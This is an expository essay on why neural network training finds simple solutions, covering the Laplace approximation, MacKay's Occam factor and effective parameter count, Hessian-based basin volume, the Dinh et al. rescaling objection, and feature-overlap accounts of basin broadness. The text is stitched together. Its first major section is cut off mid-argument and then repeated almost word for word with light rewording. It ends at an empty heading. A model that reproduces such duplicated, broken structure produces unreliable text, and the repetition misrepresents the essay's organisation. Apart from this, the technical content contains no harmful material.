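# The Laplace approximation, basin broadness and why training finds simple solutions

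## How does the curvature of the loss become a measure of complexity?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a given setting of the weights, the network turns each input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The loss measures how badly those outputs miss the right answers on a set of training examples. Since the loss depends on the weights, we can picture it as a landscape in which each point on the ground is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves the weights downhill. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the slope on a small random batch of examples, takes a short step down it, and repeats with a new batch until it settles near a minimum, a point from which no small step lowers the loss. The loss basin is the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below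 a chosen threshold. A line of work that began in Bayesian statistics connects the breadth of a basin with the simplicity of the function the network has learned, and uses that connection to explain why trained networks do well on new examples.

Neural networks do well on new data even though they can memorise random labels, and this needs explaining. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They did not use random cropping of the images or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two common aids to generalisation. The network labelled every training image correctly and got 85.75% of the test images right. When they trained it the same way on random labels, it again fitted every training image but scored 9.78%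 on the test, which is chance. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can also memorise true labels for half the images and wrong labels for the other half. So some weights fit the first half perfectly and fail on the second, but ordinary training on the first half seldom finds them.

One explanation runs in four steps:

1. The curvature of the loss at a minimum measures the volume of the basin.
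2. A large volume means that the data pin down few effective parameters.
3. Few effective parameters mean a simple function, and simple functions generalise.
4. SGD finds basins in proportion to their volume.

The first two steps are mostly mathematics, and the last two are claims about real networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) distinguishes the "flat minima hypothesis", that broad minima generalise better, from the "volume hypothesis", that gradient descent favours large basins, because either can be false while the other is true. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the experiments on the volume hypothesis as seemingly contradictory.

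### The Laplace approximation and the Occam factor

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution given the data. For a neural network, the prior is often the distribution used to initialize the weights. With a suitable loss, the probability of the data D given weights w is exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. Averaging this probability over the prior φ(w) gives the model evidence, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) φ(w) dw. The evidence is higher when a good share of the prior fits the data than when only a very precise setting of the weights does.

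The integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so nobody computes it directly. The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand by a Gaussian. Write M(w) for −log[p(D | w) φ(w)], and let ŵ be the point where M is lowest, the peak of the posterior. The slope of M is zero there, so the first term that matters in its expansion is quadratic:

M(w) ≈ M(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ)

Here A is the Hessian of M, the d × d matrix of second derivatives for a network with d weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in d perpendicular directions. Exponentiating −M turns the quadratic into a Gaussian, and along those directions the integral splits into d one-dimensional ones, each equal to √(2π) divided by the square root of the curvature. The product of the curvatures is the determinant of A, so

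p(D) ≈ p(D | ŵ) · φ(ŵ) · (2π)^(d/2) / √det A

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, gave this formula its standard interpretation. The first factor is the best fit the model can achieve. The rest is the "Occam factor", roughly the volume of weights the posterior allows divided by the volume the prior allowed. If a model has a single weight, with a prior spread evenly over an interval of width 10 and a posterior of width 0.1, its Occam factor is 1/100. The data have ruled out 99 of every 100 settings, and the formula multiplies the best fit by 1/100 as a penalty for requiring such precision. Sharper curvature makes the posterior narrower and the penalty larger.

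The Bayesian Information Criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, follows in two lines. The matrix A is n times the Hessian H of the average loss, plus a contribution from the prior that does not grow with the data. For large n its determinant is therefore close to nᵈ det H, and minus the logarithm of the evidence, the free energy, becomes

−log p(D) ≈ nL(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + terms that stay bounded

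The Bayesian information criterion keeps only the two terms of the Laplace approximation that grow with the number of data points n, which are the total loss at the minimum and ½ log n for each weight. Textbooks usually double both terms. Each weight adds ½ log n because the posterior narrows in every direction in proportion to 1/√n.

This penalty is absurdly large for the CIFAR-10 network above. With 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, it comes to about 8.9 million nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Guessing all 50,000 labels at random gives a total loss of only about 115,000 nats, so the criterion would rank random guessing above any network of that size. The derivation assumed far more examples than weights, and positive curvature in every direction. Large networks violate both assumptions, and for their evidence to be reasonably high, most weights must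 add much less than ½ log n to the penalty.

### Counting the parameters that the data determine

MacKay's paper also contains a better count, which he credits to the physicists Stephen Gull and John Skilling. Take a Gaussian prior centred on zero with precision α (one over its variance), and let λᵢ be the curvatures of the total loss nL without the prior. The effective number of parameters is

γ = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

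Each term, λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the data constrain one direction compared with the prior. The most probable value in that direction under the posterior is the value that best fits the data, multiplied by this fraction. It is therefore close to the best-fitting value when the fraction is near 1, and close to zero, whatever the data are, when the fraction is near 0.

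Take three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and prior precision 1.

| Curvature λ | Effective parameters, λ/(λ+1) | Narrowing from prior to posterior, √(λ+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 10.05 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.005 |
| All three | 1.5 (sum) | 14.3 (product) |

The model has three parameters, but its effective number of parameters is one and a half. The posterior has about a fourteenth of the prior's volume, and nearly all of the shrinkage is in one direction.

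The table also shows that volume can change a lot while the effective parameter count hardly changes. Raising the largest curvature from 100 to 10,000 increases the effective count only from 1.50 to 1.51, but reduces the volume by another factor of ten. This is because the count depends on whether the data determine a direction, while the volume also depends on how precisely they determine it. A basin with a larger volume than another usually has fewer effective parameters, but it can have more.

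In the linear models MacKay studied, γ is directly linked to overfitting because each well-determined parameter typically absorbs one unit of the noise in the data along with the signal. The misfit left after fitting N noisy points is therefore about N − γ units, whereas the older recipe subtracts the full number of parameters from N. He fitted a curve built from 60 bumps to a small data set. With α at 6,000 the curve was too flat to follow the data, and with α near zero it swung wildly as it fitted the noise. The evidence peaked at α = 2.5. MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, had already applied the framework to neural networks to compare architectures and set the strength of weight decay.

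This algebra alone does not show that having few effective parameters makes a function simple, or that a simple function generalises well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems tie generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning its limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of one trained model. That simplicity also depends on the language of description, since changing the encoding can change which functions have short descriptions. They accept that some bounds apply to single models, but these are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be ones the prior favours. On this view, a preference for simple functions rests on an assumption about the world or about how people assemble data sets, which may be a very good assumption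 but is not proved by the Occam factor.

### The basin as an ellipsoid

The idea that breadth is a sign of simplicity in neural networks is almost as old as MacKay's paper. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) designed a training algorithm that searches for large connected regions of nearly constant error. Later authors cite their longer 1997 journal article as the origin of the "flat minimum". Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued from minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. If the loss hardly changes when the weights move, a few digits are enough to record each weight, so the network has a short description.

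Hebbar (2022), in *Hessian and Basin volume*, a primer on the discussion forum LessWrong, turned this into elementary geometry. Suppose the loss is zero at the minimum and every eigenvalue λᵢ of its Hessian H is positive. Walk a distance x from the minimum in the i-th direction and the loss rises to ½λᵢx². It reaches a threshold T at distance √(2T/λᵢ). The basin is then an ellipsoid with those radii, and its volume is

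V = c_d · (2T)^(d/2) / √det H

where c_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. Apart from constants this is the determinant factor of the Laplace approximation, with a sharp edge in place of the Gaussian's soft one. Measured against the initial distribution of the weights, −log₂ V is also the number of bits it takes to locate the basin.

The formula gives an infinite volume if any eigenvalue is zero, and deep networks almost always have some zero eigenvalues. The cause can be mundane. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that several pixels were blank in every image of a digit dataset, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the loss. Zero eigenvalues can also come from features that the network shares or duplicates, which makes them interesting in their own right.

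Hebbar fixes this by weighting the volume by the distribution of initial weights, so that regions too far out for training to reach count for little. In practice, this means adding a constant to every eigenvalue. The constant is the strength of the weight decay plus a term of the order of 1/σ², where σ is the spread of the initial weights. A perfectly flat direction then contributes a long but finite radius. The constant plays the same role as α in MacKay's formula, so the corrected ellipsoid and the Occam factor largely coincide.

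Hebbar calls the repair only "somewhat principled", and the choice of constant matters. It is unclear whether σ should describe the weights at the start of training or the size they are likely to have at the end. If one basin has a thousand more flat directions than another, a tenfold cut in the constant multiplies the ratio of its volume to the other's by about 10^500. Changing the constant will often leave the same basin larger, but no particular value of the ratio deserves much trust.

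Many published measures of flatness use the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, whereas Hebbar's formula uses the determinant, which is their product. The trace takes little compute to estimate, by averaging the second derivative over random directions. But it is nearly insensitive to changes in the small eigenvalues, which correspond to the long axes of the ellipsoid, because they add so little to the sum. If the middle curvature in the earlier example of 100, 1 and 0.01 is lowered to 0.01, the trace drops only from 101.01 to 100.02, about 1%, while the volume grows tenfold.

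Even estimators designed to measure the volume can end up measuring something closer to the trace. One method moves away from the minimum in random directions, records the distance at which the loss crosses the threshold in each, and averages the d-th power of that distance. The average is correct in principle, but a few very rare directions dominate it, and a realistic sample misses them. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the result is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Hebbar recommends estimating the whole spectrum of eigenvalues with a standard numerical method (stochastic Lanczos quadrature), adding the constant to each eigenvalue, and multiplying the results.

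### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known criticism of flatness. It uses a property of the rectified linear unit, a common artificial neuron that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into such a neuron by ten and dividing the weights coming out by ten leaves the network's function unchanged.

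Minima that compute the same function can have very different curvature. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b might have the loss ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. On that curve the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 1, so its trace is a² + b² and its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), which makes the second minimum about fifty times sharper by this measure. The trace therefore can't be measuring a property of the function, which is what determines how well the network generalises. The bare determinant is zero at both points, so it doesn't distinguish them.

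Dinh and colleagues proved more generally that any minimum of a one-hidden-layer rectified network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent setting of the weights whose largest eigenvalue, and hence trace, exceeds any chosen number. Volume without a prior is no better a measure, because it is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero. Repeatedly rescaling the layers turns a small box of low loss around the minimum into infinitely many such boxes. When the two layers have equally many weights, the boxes can be chosen so that they all have the same volume and none overlap; otherwise the boxes themselves grow without limit.

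A defender of basin volume can answer that (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same valley, and that the argument was about the volume of the whole valley. Under a fixed prior, that volume doesn't depend on the point from which it is measured. Suppose a and b have independent standard normal priors, and the threshold requires ab to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The valley with both weights positive then holds about 1.3% of the prior probability. Nearly all of that probability is far closer to (1, 1) than to (10, 0.1), where the prior density is lower by a factor of e^49.

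A similar answer applies to the broader objection from Dinh and colleagues that a change of coordinates can make any minimum look flat or sharp. Where the Hessian is invertible, changing coordinates multiplies √det H and the prior density by the same factor, so their ratio, which enters the evidence, doesn't change. The trace of the Hessian also depends on the coordinates, but no matching factor cancels its change.

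I think this answer succeeds against the objection as stated, but it gives something up.

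## How does the curvature of the loss become a measure of complexity?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For any given weights, the network turns each input (such as a photograph) into an output (such as the label "cat"). The loss measures how badly these outputs miss the right answers on a set of training examples. Because the loss depends on the weights, we can picture it as a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves the weights downhill, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD computes the slope on a small random batch of examples, takes a short step down it, and repeats with a new batch until it settles near a minimum, a point from which no small step lowers the loss. The connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below a chosen threshold is called its loss basin.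 Research rooted in Bayesian statistics connects the breadth of a basin with the simplicity of the function the network has learned, and uses that connection to explain why trained networks do well on new examples.

We need to explain why neural networks do well on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They switched off random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two common aids to generalisation. The network labelled every training image correctly and got 85.75% of the test images right. When they trained it the same way on random labels, it again fitted every training image but scored 9.78% on the test, about what chance would give. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can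 also memorise true labels for half the images and wrong labels for the other half. So some settings of the weights fit the first half perfectly and fail on the second, but ordinary training on the first half seldom finds them.

One explanation runs in four steps:

1. The curvature of the loss at a minimum measures the volume of the basin.
2. A large volume means that the data pin down few effective parameters.
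3. Few effective parameters mean a simple function, and simple functions generalise.
4. SGD finds basins in proportion to their volume.

The first two steps are mostly mathematics, and the last two are claims about real networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) distinguishes the "flat minima hypothesis", that broad minima generalise better, from the "volume hypothesis", that gradient descent favours large basins, because either can be false while the other is true. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes recent experiments on the volume hypothesis as seemingly contradictory.

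### The Laplace approximation and the Occam factor

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution given the data. For a neural network, the prior is often the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. With a suitable loss, the probability of the data D given weights w is exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of examples and L the average loss. Averaging this probability over the prior φ(w) gives the model evidence, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) φ(w) dw. The evidence is higher when a large share of the prior fits the data than when only a very precise setting of the weights does.

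The integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so nobody computes it directly. The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand by a Gaussian. Write M(w) for −log[p(D | w) φ(w)], and let ŵ be the point where M is lowest, the peak of the posterior. The slope of M is zero there, so the first term that matters in its expansion is quadratic:

M(w) ≈ M(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ)

Here A is the Hessian of M, the d × d matrix of second derivatives for a network with d weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in d perpendicular directions. Exponentiating −M turns the quadratic into a Gaussian, and along those directions the integral splits into d one-dimensional ones, each equal to √(2π) divided by the square root of the curvature. The product of the curvatures is the determinant of A, so

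p(D) ≈ p(D | ŵ) · φ(ŵ) · (2π)^(d/2) / √det A

*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) splits the formula into the best fit the model can achieve and an "Occam factor", which is roughly the volume of weights that the posterior still allows divided by the volume that the prior allowed. If a model has a single weight, with a prior spread evenly over an interval of width 10 and a posterior of width 0.1, its Occam factor is 1/100, so the evidence is about a hundredth of the best-fit likelihood. Sharper curvature makes the posterior narrower, which shrinks the Occam factor and so increases the penalty.

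The Bayesian Information Criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, follows in two lines. The matrix A is n times the Hessian H of the average loss, plus a contribution from the prior that does not grow with the data. For large n its determinant is therefore close to nᵈ det H, and minus the logarithm of the evidence, the free energy, becomes

−log p(D) ≈ nL(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + terms that stay bounded

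The Bayesian information criterion keeps the two terms that grow with the number of examples n (textbooks usually double both). Each weight adds ½ log n because the posterior's width in every direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

For the CIFAR-10 network above, with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, the penalty is about 8.9 million nats (units of information in natural logarithms). Guessing all 50,000 labels at random gives a total loss of only about 115,000 nats, so by this criterion random guessing beats any network of that size. The derivation assumed far more examples than weights, and positive curvature in every direction. Large networks violate both assumptions. They can have higher evidence than random guessing only if most of their weights add much less than ½ log n to the penalty.

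### Counting the parameters that the data determine

MacKay's paper also contains a better count, part of a framework that he credits to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. Take a Gaussian prior centred on zero with precision α (one over its variance), and let λᵢ be the curvatures of the total loss nL without the prior. The effective number of parameters is

γ = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

Each term, λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the data constrain one direction relative to the prior. Multiplying the best-fitting value in that direction by this fraction gives the most probable value under the posterior. The most probable value is therefore close to the best-fitting value when the fraction is near 1, and close to the prior's centre when it is near 0.

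Take three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and prior precision 1.

| Curvature λ | Effective parameters, λ/(λ+1) | Narrowing from prior to posterior, √(λ+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 10.05 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.005 |
| All three | 1.5 (sum) | 14.3 (product) |

The model has three parameters, but its effective number of parameters is one and a half. The posterior occupies about a fourteenth of the prior's volume, and nearly all of the shrinkage is in one direction.

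A basin with a smaller volume usually has a higher effective parameter count, but not always. If the largest curvature rises from 100 to 10,000, the effective count barely changes, from 1.50 to 1.51, while the volume falls by another factor of ten. This is because the count depends on whether the data determine a direction, while the volume also depends on how precisely they determine it.

In the linear models that MacKay studied, γ is directly linked to overfitting. Every well-determined parameter typically fits one unit of the noise in the data along with the signal, so the misfit left after fitting N noisy points is about N − γ units. An older recipe subtracts the full number of parameters instead of γ. MacKay fitted a curve built from 60 bumps to a small data set. With α at 6,000 the curve was too flat to follow the data, and with α near zero it swung wildly and fitted the noise. The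 evidence peaked at α = 2.5. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991) applied the same framework to neural networks, to compare architectures and to choose the type and strength of weight decay.

This algebra alone does not show that a solution with few effective parameters is a simple function, or that a simple function generalises well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the classical theorems tie generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning its limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of one trained model. Such simplicity also depends on the encoding, because a function with a short description in one encoding may have a long description in another. They accept that some bounds do apply to single models, but those bounds are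 tight only if the prior favours the functions that fit the data. On this view, a preference for simple functions is an assumption about the world, or about how people assemble data sets. The Occam factor does not prove this assumption, though it may be a very good one.

### The basin as an ellipsoid

The idea that breadth signals simplicity in neural networks is almost as old as MacKay's paper. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, designed a training algorithm that searches for large connected regions of nearly constant error. Later authors cite their longer 1997 journal article as the origin of the "flat minimum". Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued from minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. If the loss hardly changes when the weights move, a few digits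 are enough to record each weight, so the network has a short description.

Hebbar (2022), in *Hessian and Basin volume*, a primer on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts the matter as elementary geometry. Suppose the loss is zero at the minimum and every eigenvalue λᵢ of its Hessian H is positive. Walk a distance x from the minimum in the i-th direction and the loss rises to ½λᵢx². It reaches a threshold T at distance √(2T/λᵢ). The basin is then an ellipsoid with those radii, and its volume is

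V = B · (2T)^(d/2) / √det H

where B is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. Apart from constants this is the determinant factor of the Laplace approximation, with a sharp edge in place of the Gaussian's soft one. If V is the share of the initial weight distribution that falls inside the basin, −log₂ V is also the number of bits it takes to locate the basin.

If any eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume, and deep networks almost always have some zero eigenvalues. Some can have mundane causes. For example, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that several pixel positions in a set of digit images were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without effect. Zero eigenvalues can also indicate features that the network shares, which makes them interesting in their own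 right.

Hebbar repairs this by weighting the volume by the distribution of initial weights, because regions too far out for training to reach don't matter. In practice, this means adding a constant to every eigenvalue. The constant is the strength of the weight decay plus a term of order 1/σ², where σ is the spread of the initial weights. A perfectly flat direction then has a long but finite radius. The constant plays the same role as α in MacKay's formula, so the repaired ellipsoid and the Occam factor largely coincide.

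Hebbar calls the weighting only "somewhat principled", and the choice of constant matters. σ could describe the weights at the start of training or the size they are likely to have at the end. If one basin has a thousand more flat directions than another, a tenfold cut in the constant changes the ratio of their volumes by a factor of about 10^500. The same basin will often still be the larger one, but no particular value for the ratio deserves much trust.

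Many published measures of flatness use the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), whereas Hebbar's formula uses the determinant (their product). The trace is easy to estimate by averaging the second derivative over random directions. But small eigenvalues, which correspond to the long axes of the ellipsoid, add little to the sum, so the trace may hardly change even when the volume changes a lot. In the earlier example with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, lowering the middle one to 0.01 reduces the trace by about 1%, from 101.01 to 100.02, but makes the volume ten times larger.

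Even estimators of the volume itself can end up measuring something closer to the trace. One method picks random directions from the minimum, measures the distance in each before the loss crosses the threshold, and averages the d-th power of that distance. The average is correct in principle, but a few very rare directions dominate it, and a realistic sample misses them. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the result is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Hebbar recommends estimating the whole spectrum of eigenvalues with stochastic Lanczos quadrature, shifting the eigenvalues by the constant, and then taking their product.

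### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made the best-known criticism of flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Their argument uses a property of the rectified linear unit, a common artificial neuron that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into such a neuron by ten and dividing the weights coming out by ten leaves the network computing exactly the same function.

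The trace of the Hessian can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. On that curve the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 1, so its trace is a² + b² and its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so it cannot be a property of the function, which is what determines how well the network generalises. The determinant on its own is zero at both points, so it cannot distinguish simple solutions from complex ones.

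Dinh and colleagues proved the general version. For any minimum of a one-hidden-layer rectified network with a non-zero Hessian, there is an equivalent setting of the weights where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and hence its trace, exceeds any chosen number. Volume without a prior also fails as a measure, because it is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero. Repeatedly rescaling the layers turns a small box of low loss around the minimum into a sequence of other low-loss boxes. If the two layers have equally many weights, this gives infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of the same volume; otherwise, the volume of the boxes grows without limit.

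A defender of basin volume can answer that (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in a single valley, and that the argument was about the volume of that valley. Under a fixed prior, this volume is the same whichever point in the valley we start from. If a and b have independent standard normal priors and the threshold requires ab to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the valley with both weights positive contains about 1.3% of the prior probability. Nearly all of that probability lies far closer to (1, 1) than to (10, 0.1), where the prior density is lower by a factor of e^49.

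A similar answer applies to the broader objection from Dinh and colleagues that a change of coordinates can make any minimum look flat or sharp. Where the Hessian is invertible, new coordinates multiply √det H and the prior density by the same factor, so their ratio, which enters the evidence, does not change. A change of coordinates can also alter the trace of the Hessian, but the prior density does not cancel that change.

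This meets the objection as stated, but the curvature at one point no longer yields the volume, which now takes an integral along the whole valley. In a large network, the valley may also contain different functions, since Fan and colleagues note that test loss can vary a good deal across a connected region of low training loss. They therefore prefer a local volume, that of the part of the basin that straight lines from the trained weights can reach without leaving it. In the two-weight example, they find that this volume is the same from every point on the curve, because stretching a and shrinking b by the same factor keeps lines straight, maps the valley onto itself and preserves area. They leave open whether the result holds in higher dimensions, but the algebra of Dinh and colleagues implies that it generally does not, since rescaling two layers of different sizes changes volumes. In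 their experiments, Fan and colleagues mostly scale each random step by the size of the weights it changes, which is meant to correct for this.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, propose tr(G⁻¹H) as a measure of sharpness intended to be unaffected by rescaling. Here G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights. At a minimum, G and H transform in the same way under a change of coordinates, so the trace stays the same. The proof requires G to have an inverse, but G has none in a valley such as ab = 1, because moving along the valley changes no prediction. In that example, with unit noise, G equals H, so ignoring the flat direction gives the value 1 everywhere on the curve. This value is invariant, but it only counts the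 directions that change the predictions. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues compute a version that keeps just the diagonal of G, which they say is only approximately invariant.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the entropy of the normalised Hessian spectrum, which is invariant to rescaling the layers but not to non-linear changes of coordinates. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) chooses, among all equivalent rescalings, the one that brings the trained weights closest to the prior, so its bound on test error is never looser than the original. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) goes further, arguing that sharpness should be interpreted in terms of the complexity of the learned function, and that flat minima should not be preferred in general.

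*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) gives the cleanest construction. It treats all weights that differ only by rescaling or by reordering the neurons as a single point, and measures curvature there. In the two-weight example, this means using the product p = ab as the only coordinate. The loss becomes ½(p − 1)², and the curvature is 1 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every minimum between them. The method covers simple shallow networks, and only at what the paper calls regular weights, which exclude networks with a dead neuron or with two neurons that compute the same feature. A smaller network could compute the same function in those cases, so the method leaves out the settings where a count of effective parameters would be most informative.

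## What makes one basin broader than another?

Dead neurons and duplicated features, which Dong and Cheng's construction leaves out, both give a network weights that the data do not determine. Two LessWrong posts from 2022 looked for the general cause. Both start from the gradient of the network's output on each training input, which lists how sensitive that output is to each weight.

### Discarded information

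Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022) considers a network with N weights and k training inputs that outputs a single number. Requiring a particular output on one input puts one equation on the weights, which normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. The set of weights that fit all k inputs exactly therefore normally has N − k dimensions, or more if some of the equations are redundant.

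Write gᵢ for the gradient of the output on input i, and let G be the N × k matrix with these gradients as its columns. The rank of G is the number of linearly independent gradients. Moving along the solution set changes none of the training outputs, so every direction along it is perpendicular to every gradient. That leaves

dim(solution set) ≤ N − rank(G)

A large solution set therefore needs dependent gradients, and Hebbar argues that these usually arise when the network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. For example, suppose a network computes c + b·max(0, ax) and is trained to output 0, 0 and 1 on the inputs −2, −1 and 1. The weights a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 fit perfectly. With these weights, the rectifier turns both negative inputs into zero, so the rest of the network receives the same value for both. The gradients of the three outputs with respect to (a, b, c) are (0, 0,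 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their rank is 2, and the solutions form a curve, ab = 1 with c = 0, whereas three independent gradients would have left only isolated points.

Gradients for different inputs are more likely to be linearly dependent if the network loses the information that distinguishes those inputs in an early layer. Suppose five inputs produce identical activations (neuron outputs) at some layer. The derivatives with respect to every later weight are also identical, so the five gradients can differ only in the earlier weights. If there are three earlier weights, the gradients lie in a space of at most four dimensions and must be dependent. Rectified neurons strengthen the effect, because a neuron that outputs zero passes no gradient back to the weights before it.

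In Hebbar's experiments on networks with about 20 weights and four data points, neither the dimension of the solution set nor the complexity of the network's circuit predicted well which solution training would find. He had expected training to favour higher-dimensional solution sets, other things being equal, because training should reach them from a larger region of weight space. He later added that the more surplus weights a network had, the less often training found a solution whose Hessian had less than the maximum possible rank. Yet with more surplus weights, the networks generalised more consistently from run to run, in a natural-looking way that no simple circuit could model, and he wrote that he was "quite confused".

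These are tiny networks, and he reported the results informally. But dimension alone might predict badly for good reasons. Hebbar listed three things that his analysis neglected: the number of separate solution sets, the basin's width in the directions that are not flat, and the solutions' distance from the origin. Lower-dimensional solution sets can occupy more volume in total if there are many more of them. Width matters just as much once a prior limits how far the flat directions extend. One extra flat direction might multiply a basin's volume by 100, but halving its width in ten other directions would divide the volume by 1,024.

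### The Hessian as a table of overlaps

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, bring those other directions into the account. Their derivation takes a few lines of calculus. With squared error, the total loss is

L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Differentiating twice, with respect to weights j and k, gives two terms:

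Hⱼₖ = Σᵢ ∂ⱼf(xᵢ) · ∂ₖf(xᵢ) + Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · ∂ⱼ∂ₖf(xᵢ)

If the network fits every example perfectly, every error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero and the second sum vanishes. The remaining term is the derivative for weight j times the derivative for weight k, summed over the inputs, which is the inner product of the two derivatives as functions over the data. In Hebbar's notation, H = GGᵀ.

McDougall and colleagues call these derivatives the network's features. The eigenvectors of H are combinations of features that are orthogonal over the training data, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero. Each eigenvalue is the squared size of one combination. A large, independent feature makes the basin narrow in one direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that the network has fewer independent features than weights.

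Their example is a network that computes f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x). The derivatives with respect to the three weights are 1, x and cos(x). On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the Hessian is

| | 1 | x | cos(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 | 2.08 |
| **x** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **cos(x)** | 2.08 | 0 | 1.58 |

Its eigenvalues are about 4.49, 2 and 0.094. The feature x is orthogonal to the other two. The constant and the cosine overlap heavily, because the cosine's values on these inputs are 0.54, 1 and 0.54, which resemble a constant. Raising both of their weights together changes the outputs a lot, which gives the eigenvalue of 4.49. If one weight rises and the other falls, the effects mostly cancel, which gives 0.094. The basin is about seven times longer in that direction than in its narrowest one. With a prior precision of 1, MacKay's formula gives this network about 1.57 effective parameters.

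If we remove the input 0, the cosine is 0.54 on both remaining inputs, −1 and 1, so it is an exact multiple of the constant. The eigenvalues become 2.58, 2 and 0. Raising Θ₂ by 1 and lowering Θ₀ by 0.54 now changes neither training output, so the basin is infinitely long in that direction, even though the network is the same.

Broadness therefore depends on the data as well as the network. If the inputs were spread evenly from −π to π, the three features would be orthogonal, and the smallest curvature per input would be 0.5, about sixteen times its value on −1, 0 and 1. A direction can also be flat for only some inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that looks for such directions, in which one can remove part of the weights without affecting the output on those inputs.

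This dependence complicates the link between breadth and generalisation. The move that leaves the outputs at −1 and 1 unchanged raises the output at 0 by 0.46. So the flat valley contains networks that fit the training data identically but give different outputs on a new input, and its breadth comes from a gap in the data. Something else, such as weight decay, has to determine which of these networks training finds.

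### Becker-Kahn's objections

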